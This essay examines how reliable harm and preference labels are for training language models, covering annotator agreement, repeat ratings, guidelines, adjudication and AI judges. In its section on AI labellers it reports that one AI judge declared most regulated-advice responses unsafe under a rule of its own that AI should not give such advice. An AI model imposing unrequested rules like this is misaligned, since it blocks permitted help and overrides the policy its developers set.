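Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. If they guess on hard items as if tossing a coin, their guesses match half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply about 200 hard items, and about 100 of those are among the 900 agreements. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate, with 95% confidence, that up to 13.8% of the agreed labels could be matching guesses. In another example, five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items and kappa is about 0.64. Five coin tosses seldom all match, so at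 most 5% of the unanimous labels are likely to be luck. A dataset with a lower kappa can therefore contain a cleaner set of agreed labels.

Under the same model, if the 63% agreement rate on harmlessness comparisons comes from coin tosses on 74% of pairs, more than half of the agreed labels match only by luck. Among pairs on which five raters were unanimous, about 15% of the labels would match only by luck.

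Hard items also tend to resemble each other. Dark jokes, for example, might be consistently difficult to judge. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman warn that random labels in a cluster of similar hard items can make a model misclassify easy items, which they call "hard case bias". They report that more data shrinks the worst-case bias if the model minimises its number of errors, but that the bias can stay constant for the voted perceptron, an older learning algorithm. These results don't establish what happens with modern preference models.

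### Asking the same person twice

People may also disagree because they have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common in the data used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and that researchers should check for it before deciding how to combine people's answers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change with the wording.

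Some of their evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most of the prompts were borderline. The ratings are of users' requests, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge AI responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, but annotators rated it more than 15 points below the milder one in 7.9% of cases.

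Two of the equivalent pairs illustrate the difference between random and patterned disagreement:

| Subject of the two prompts | Ratings that differed by more than 30 points | Average for one wording | Average for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual annotators were about equally inconsistent on both subjects. For the app, their changes mostly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and a model trained on these ratings could learn that one wording is less dangerous. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't correct that. But only one researcher judged whether the pairs were equivalent, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts.

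Ghafouri and colleagues also used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot replies. Some people scored an identical reply to an identical prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In one, a person gave a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person probably had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a view on the spot and emphasised different things each time. For instance, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

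These proportions don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. Their estimates of that rate also differ, with scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of the 683 near-identical pairs in the main analysis but in 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs in a robustness check. PRISM's scores measure how much people liked a reply, not how harmful they thought it was.

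### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

If inconsistent raters also tend to judge harm more leniently, their labels will add noise and also shift a model's standards. To test whether they do, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided that by how much the same person's ratings varied within random groups of prompts. A ratio of 1 means someone's ratings within a theme were no more alike than their ratings of randomly chosen prompts.

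People with below-median ratios, whom the paper treats as more consistent, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

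The published figure of 18.6% may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is about 11%, but the two counts together make almost 19%, so the published figure may combine them.

Prompts on the same theme ranged from mild to severe, so the ratio may also make raters look less consistent when they notice real differences. Someone who gives 30 to a question about warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods will look less consistent than someone who rates every self-harm prompt at about 95. Strict raters may therefore seem more reliable partly because they put everything near the top of the scale.

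Ghafouri and colleagues describe whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve the trained model as an open question. Companies probably couldn't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting different kinds of people, because age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

### Three psychiatrists

Experts can also disagree in a pattern, even with detailed instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, they rated the responses on eight five-point scales, including the severity and likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, which is poor by the usual standards.

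The lowest figure, 0.087, was for how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of all responses a 2. A colleague was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that this colleague gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither standard.

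This version of the ICC counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, so a value of 0.087 doesn't mean that the psychiatrists would rank the responses in opposite orders. A rater who gives nearly every response the same score also provides little information about which ones are better. A constant gap would matter less in comparisons, where each rater judges both responses by the same standard.

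Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, individual ratings differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm, and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, though small on a five-point scale. The average for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations was also 0.60.

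In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized avoiding direct harm, another cared most about whether the person would feel understood and go on to seek help, and the third focused on the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The ratings of AI limits strongly support this, but the evidence for the other scales is weaker. None of the psychiatrists rated a response twice, so the study can't distinguish stable differences between them from inconsistency within each one. Three people also can't represent the range of opinion in psychiatry.

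### Differences between groups

Larger studies have tested whether judgements of harm vary with people's backgrounds. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of AI conversations, each with many safety ratings, and detailed information about the raters. One version has 990 conversations, each rated by an average of 52 people.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed DICES and seven other datasets. They grouped raters' countries into cultural zones, based largely on an international survey of values. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity.

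These differences were small on average, with cultural zone and demographics each explaining only about 5% of the variation between raters. But they mattered more for some items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without adequate cultural representation among raters, about 10% of items could be labeled safe even though people from some cultures would consider them unsafe. Adding more raters from the same background would make the "safe" label on those items look more certain.

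Li and colleagues similarly found that people's traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings in *PluriHarms*, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

Even small group differences can affect a trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. They then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. According to an AI judge, the models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses, by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

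People in the same group still disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. A company that recruited only one of these groups would change the standard its model learned, but its raters would still disagree often.

### Error, an unclear question or different values

Patterned disagreement can have at least three causes: error, different understandings of the question, and real differences in values. Asking the same rater again can reveal error or the lack of a settled view, but it won't show that the question was unclear, because a rater may apply an unusual definition of "harmful" consistently. To find that out, researchers need to ask raters how they understood the task. If raters understood the question the same way and give stable answers but still disagree, a difference in values is the most likely explanation.

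If the disagreement is error, researchers should train the model on the one right answer, which they might estimate by majority vote or by asking an expert. Yeh and colleagues' review found that some labels in Anthropic's data are plainly wrong. But removing supposed errors can also remove legitimate minority views. A rule that discarded outliers would drop the strict psychiatrist's ratings, even though the psychiatrist had a clear reason for each low score. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking raters against their own earlier answers instead of against the majority. That protects people who are consistently in the minority, but it doesn't catch a mistake that everyone makes consistently. Someone would have to look up the safe dose to find the careful team's mistake about medicines.

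If the question is unclear, researchers should rewrite it, and the target becomes whatever the written policy requires. The psychiatrists might have agreed much more about the limits of AI if they had been told whether a response must state that it comes from an AI. Jafari and colleagues object that such a rule wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it would make one expert apply a standard they reject, and the higher agreement would show only that people had followed instructions. But the assistant will either include the statement or leave it out, so some standard has to prevail. Jafari and colleagues also point out that averaging experts' scores is itself a policy choice and can produce a standard nobody holds. People can at least read a written rule and argue for changing it.

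If people hold different values, a model could be trained to predict the distribution of their views, for example that 70% of people would call a response harmful. A standard preference model can't represent that distribution properly. It learns the same score gap when everyone mildly prefers response A as when 70% of people strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B.

Ali and colleagues found that keeping disagreement in the training data can also make a model less toxic. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the items with unanimous ratings. Part of the advantage may come from having more training examples. But training on each item's average rating, which gives one label per item as a majority vote does, reduced toxicity by nearly as much (0.229). Lower toxicity doesn't show that a model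 represents everyone's views, so these results support keeping information about disagreement more than any particular way of using it.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that a distribution of answers isn't necessarily a distribution of values. If the 30% who prefer B were guessing or reacting to the wording, a model that preserves their answers will reproduce noise as if it were a minority opinion. This is a good reason to test first whether answers are stable, but it isn't a reason to leave out disagreements that pass the test, and Ghafouri and colleagues also favour representing those.

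Even if a model learns the distribution of ratings accurately, its developer still has to decide how much objection, and from whom, is enough to block a response. Suppose 10% of all raters call a response harmful, but 40% of one group do. A majority vote would allow the response, but a rule against anything that a third of any group objects to would block it.

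## What raises the quality of harm labels, and by how much?

Detailed written rules have the best evidence. In a randomised experiment on hateful posts, agreement was 94% with detailed rules and 74% without them. Extra raters help when mistakes are random, but they add nothing when opinion is truly split evenly, and they can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

### More raters per item

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 24.5% of the time, the flip rate that would produce 63% agreement. A majority vote is then right more often than a single rater:

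| Raters per comparison | Majority vote is right | Reliability of the average vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.76 |

On true ties, a vote is a coin flip no matter how many raters take part. If 60% of comparisons were ties and raters agreed 82.5% of the time on the rest, using three raters instead of one would raise accuracy on the non-ties from 90% to 97% but leave the labels on ties random.

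The margin of the vote also matters. At the same 24.5% flip rate, a unanimous vote of three is right 97% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right only 75.5%, no better than one person's label. Researchers can save money by collecting two labels and asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. This gives the same result as a majority of three and takes 2.4 labels per comparison on average.

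When harm is rare, it is useful to know how many raters must flag a response before it is probably harmful. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) studied this question for injuries caused by medical care. They had 30 physicians rate 319 case reports to find how many positive judgements would put the probability of a real injury above 50%, 75% or 95%. If 1% of responses are harmful, and raters catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of safe ones, a response flagged by two independent raters has a 77% chance of being harmful, and one flagged by three has a 98% chance.

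The last column of the table comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula also gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. Reaching 0.8 would take 12 raters per comparison at r = 0.26. Parkinson and colleagues' street-safety ratings, where a single rating has a reliability of about 0.13, would need 27. The mental health responses that three psychiatrists rated would need 10 raters on the scale where the psychiatrists agreed most and 42 on the scale where they agreed least. But the psychiatrists disagreed on that last scale because they applied different standards, so a panel of 42 would only give a precise average of those standards.

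### More raters or more items?

For training data, a fixed labeling budget usually yields more information when spent on new comparisons than on repeated labels. Anthropic's 42,000 harmlessness labels, one per comparison, would carry as much information as about 10,900 error-free labels if random flips caused all the disagreement. If three raters labeled each comparison instead, the same 42,000 labels would cover 14,000 comparisons, and the majority votes would carry as much information as about 6,800 error-free labels. Training on all three votes instead of the majority would raise that only to about 7,500.

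This calculation assumes that new comparisons are free and that the model can pool information from similar ones. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable items are scarce, as with rare kinds of harm, and in test sets, where each wrong label directly distorts the score.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, divided its budget this way, with three annotators labelling each of 950 evaluation items and one labelling each of the other 3,800. The researchers rotated the evaluation items through all 20 possible trios of their six annotators, so every pair had items in common. They could therefore see that one annotator gave the "anti-immigrant" label to 34–37% of items, compared with 16–29% for the others. With only one label per item, they couldn't have told a stricter annotator from one who happened to receive worse posts.

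### Detailed rules

None of the harm-labelling studies compared earlier isolated the effect of the rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, changed only the instructions. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and every annotator labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
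|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Prevalence doesn't explain the rise in kappa, because the published figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups (0.67 to 0.71). The short definition made no difference. Annotators who received it also tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal opinion, which suggests they were still relying on their own views.

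High agreement here means that people applied the same rules, which may be wrong. Röttger and colleagues accept this. They call labelling by shared rules "prescriptive" and recommend it when a developer wants a model to follow one policy. They recommend "descriptive" labelling, which asks for personal opinions, when the aim is to learn what different people believe. A descriptive dataset needs dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population.

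Anthropic's 2022 data neither applies a written policy nor surveys public opinion, so it doesn't serve either purpose well. Röttger and colleagues consider this middle ground the worst choice. Detailed rules also make disagreements useful, because each one shows that an annotator misapplied a rule or that the rule needs rewriting.

### Codebooks and training

Content analysts and medical researchers write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples. They have several people apply a draft to the same items, then revise it after looking at where those people disagree. In *A software‐based observational coding approach for evaluating paediatric dental pain*, four examiners coded a video of a mock dental visit. The researchers then clarified definitions and merged codes that the examiners confused, such as shaking a foot and shaking a leg. Merging codes raises agreement by removing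 a distinction. Losing the distinction between feet and legs matters little, but merging "moderate" and "severe" harm could remove the one a developer most needs.

Before-and-after measurements suggest that training helps, though few isolate its effect. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, Eastwood, Southern and colleagues (2022) trained six hospital coders to use ICD-11, the newest revision of the International Classification of Diseases. After 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice, two of the coders reached a kappa of 0.50 on 40 patients' charts. They discussed their differences, consulted experts and continued training, and by 60 charts kappa had reached 0.88.

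The 0.88 figure can't describe all 60 charts if the 0.50 describes all of the first 40. With thousands of codes to choose from, chance agreement is close to zero, so a kappa of 0.50 means about 20 matches among the first 40 charts. Even perfect agreement on the next 20 would bring the total to only 40 matches out of 60. The 0.88 must come from the later charts alone or include codes that changed after discussion. It also covers only each patient's main condition, at a broad level of the classification.

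*Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) measured the effect of a smaller intervention. Six medical students assigned codes from a large medical vocabulary. Three coded the entry criteria for clinical trials, and three coded structured hospital forms. They then had an hour of training and began using a tool that suggested codes experts had chosen for similar text. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.43 for the trial criteria and from 0.50 to 0.62 for the forms.

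Most of the first gain came from students choosing a single code more often. The share of trial criteria for which every student did so rose from 14% to 45%, and agreement on such items was already much higher. If alpha had stayed the same for these items and for all others, this shift alone would have raised overall alpha to about 0.35. Agreement on items that needed several codes rose only from 0.12 to 0.16. The study had no control group, and a tool that suggests the same code to everyone can raise agreement even when the suggestion is wrong.

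In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators in Myanmar independently labelled the same posts for hate speech, and their average agreement also rose, from 68.75% to 93% over four rounds. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so some of the rise could reflect annotators flagging fewer posts.

Experience may matter less than shared training. Hennessy and colleagues found no consistent difference in kappa between hospital coders who had processed many records and those who had processed fewer, or between full-time and part-time staff. Most of the coders had taken a two-year college course, and all worked under the same management.

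Adding a new annotator can undo the gains. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning annotators. Comparing how often each person uses each label can quickly reveal this kind of problem.

Many projects train raters until they pass a test, then report the passing score. That score tends to be too high, because raters who fail try again until they have a good batch. *The Adult Changes in Thought (ACT) Medical Records Abstraction Project* does better by also checking work after training. New staff must reach 93% agreement with a certified colleague on three charts in a row, and a second person later rechecks 5% of everyone's completed work. These rechecks can reveal raters who have drifted and rules that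 need clarifying.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication means having someone decide the items that raters disagree on. In *Stakeholder Perceptions of Key Aspects of High-Quality Cancer Care*, for example, two people independently judged whether each article was relevant, and a senior researcher settled the conflicts.

The gain from adjudicating disagreements depends on how accurate the adjudicator is. If the first two raters each make random mistakes 24.5% of the time and the adjudicator is no better, the result is a majority vote of three, which is right 85% of the time. A perfect adjudicator would raise that to 94%. The remaining 6% are items that both raters got wrong in the same way, which the adjudicator never sees because the raters agreed. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of agreed items as well would show how common these shared errors are.

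Another approach is to have raters reconsider their ratings. Reviewers in *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* judged whether medical care had caused patients' problems. After re-rating, the kappas for the three pairs of reviewers rose from 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 to 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67, respectively. The final labels may well be better, but the later kappas don't show how often two new reviewers would agree, because reviewers who revisit a disputed case may defer to a colleague or compromise.

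### A sample with enough harm in it

A random sample of ordinary conversations contains too little harm to test whether raters recognise it. Studies of other subjects sometimes avoid this problem by dropping rare categories. *Modification of an observational tool*, a study of community health workers, for example, kept only codes that applied at least 15% of the time. Harm researchers can't do that, because the rarest harms may be the worst.

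They can instead enrich the sample with responses that are likely to be harmful, and then reweight the results. Suppose a safety classifier marks 500 of 10,000 responses as suspicious. Two raters label 250 of the suspicious responses and 250 of the others:

| | Both flag | One flags | Both pass | Each response represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 33 | 27 | 190 | 2 responses |
| Others | 1 | 24 | 225 | 38 responses |

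Adding the rows without weights gives a kappa of 0.51, which describes the enriched sample. Weighting each row first gives estimates for the full dataset, in which both raters would flag 104 responses, only one would flag 966, and both would pass 8,930. Kappa is then 0.13 and agreement on harmful responses is 18%. These two figures show how far to trust one rater's flag in the full dataset. Both raters flagged some of the same suspicious responses, which shows that they can recognise the same harm. A random sample of 500 would have missed most of these responses.

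The weights also magnify the effect of chance. The single response in the second row that both raters flagged counts as 38. With no such response, agreement on harmful responses would have been 12%, and with two, it would have been 23%. Researchers should therefore label plenty of the responses the classifier didn't mark. Leaving them all out would hide any harm the classifier can't detect.

*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* shows how much the choice of cases affects measured agreement. General practitioners agreed with each other on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, with a kappa of 0.12. They agreed with the study team less often, on 69.0% of 335 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. These figures imply chance agreement of 0.92 in the first comparison and 0.51 in the second, so the labels were much more evenly split in the second.

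### Asking the same person again

Repeat ratings can show how much of the disagreement between two raters comes from unstable answers. Suppose each rater has a stable view of every item but random slips sometimes reverse it. If raters use the labels about equally often, then

correlation between people's stable views = kappa between people / kappa for the same person asked twice

Two people might agree on 63% of comparisons, for a kappa of 0.26. If each person repeats their own choice 90% of the time (kappa 0.80), the correlation between their stable views is about 0.33, and most of the disagreement comes from differences between them. If each repeats it only 68% of the time (kappa 0.36), the correlation is 0.72, and without slips they would agree on about 86% of comparisons.

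A repeat rate of 68% is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, and judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better". They could also call a tie, so some changes may have been to or from a tie rather than reversals. The study measured overall preference, and people may judge harm more consistently.

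Other raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs much later with the order reversed. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Yet alpha between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, so they probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

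Medical reviewers can also agree more with their own earlier judgments than with other reviewers. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of experts reread 25 patients' records after a year and judged again whether a drug had harmed each patient. Kappa was 0.74 between the team's two reviews but 0.24 between different raters. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the 0.24 includes zero.

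Stability also depends on the question. Members of a hospital committee who reviewed deaths a second time were fairly consistent about whether medical care had injured the patient, but much less consistent about whether the injury was preventable, according to *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*. They also found more injuries the second time. That shift is systematic, and if raters became stricter partway through a labeling project, it would change the standard the model learns.

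These checks are cheap, but *Consistency is Key*, by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found in a systematic review that language researchers seldom report them. The 2023 version notes that such measures are common in physiotherapy and speech pathology. The main precaution is to wait long enough between ratings that people don't just remember their first answer.

### AI labellers

AI models now do much of this labelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced crowdworkers' harmlessness comparisons with a language model's. Given two responses and a written principle, the model chose the response that fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. Claude ranks its own possible responses in the same way, using Anthropic's much longer 2026 statement of values.

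Using an AI model to label harm against a set of principles is prescriptive labelling with one very consistent rater. It removes most of the random disagreement between people, but any misreading of the principles becomes a systematic error that extra labels won't correct. Measuring agreement between several AI judges is one possible check for such errors.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tried this with six judges from five developers. They assessed responses to two groups of prompts, one about violence, self-harm and crime, and one about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or choosing whom to hire. For the question "Is the response safe?", in English, the results were:

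| Subject | Responses | Average agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, self-harm and crime | 56 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and decisions | 300 | 74% | −0.04 |

Much of the disagreement about advice came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice at all. The published figures imply that only about 15% of the six judges' verdicts were "unsafe", so Haiku must have given more than half of the "unsafe" ones. A majority vote would overrule Haiku without settling whether its rule was right. The instructions could settle that by stating whether a model may give this kind of advice.

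Individual judges could also be inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled one response safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, which the English version also lacked. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was most accurate.

AI judges agree with people much more on narrow questions that have a reference answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether responses to dangerous questions matched a known answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of 100 examples (kappa 0.90 to 0.92). To decide whether a response was harmful, the study instead used a majority vote of three safety classifiers, each with its own list of harms.

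### Consistent judges that are wrong

An AI judge can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of comparisons, collecting about 541,000 judgements. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent when asked the same question repeatedly, with a reliability of 0.992. But it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, and swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 19% of items. Repeating the question with the responses in the same order would never have revealed this bias.

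An AI judge that does well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the correct answer. Developers who want an AI to judge harm therefore need to test it on harm, preferably on each category of harm separately.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They explain that the labels were evenly divided between "A", "B" and "tie", and say that balanced labels raise chance agreement. An even three-way split would make chance agreement about one third.

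Balanced labels can't explain a kappa of 0.511 at 84.9% agreement, because they make chance agreement as low as possible. With three balanced labels, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.77. With two, kappa would be 0.70. A kappa of 0.511 requires chance agreement of 0.69, which two labels would produce only if one of them made up about 81% of the total.

More likely, the two figures cover different items. The 84.9% excludes every comparison that people called a tie, but kappa probably includes them. If it does, and if chance agreement is about one third, the judge matched people on only about 67% of all comparisons. The gap would then mostly reflect the judge's difficulty with ties. Recalculating agreement with ties included would settle the question.

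### What to report

Readers often can't make these checks because papers omit the figures they need. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that hate speech researchers use different coefficients, that many report none, and that published values run from 0.19 to 0.982. Even a full set of coefficients can rest on very little data. *Medical Information Provided by Transgender and Gender-Diverse Content Creators on YouTube* reports a PABAK of 0.93 and an AC1 of 0.96, both calculated from 10 of its 761 videos.

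People who publish harm labels should report:

- the full instructions, including any tie option and any AI suggestions that raters saw
- how they chose the items, how many items had more than one rater, and the weights if they enriched the sample
- every rater's individual labels under an anonymous ID, or at least the counts for each combination of labels
- agreement on harmful and safe responses separately, with confidence intervals, from before any discussion, filtering or adjudication
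- how often raters gave the same answer when asked again, and how long they waited
- who the raters were, how they were trained, and how often each one used each label
- for AI labellers, the model version and prompt, agreement with people in each category of harm, and how often swapping the responses changed the verdict
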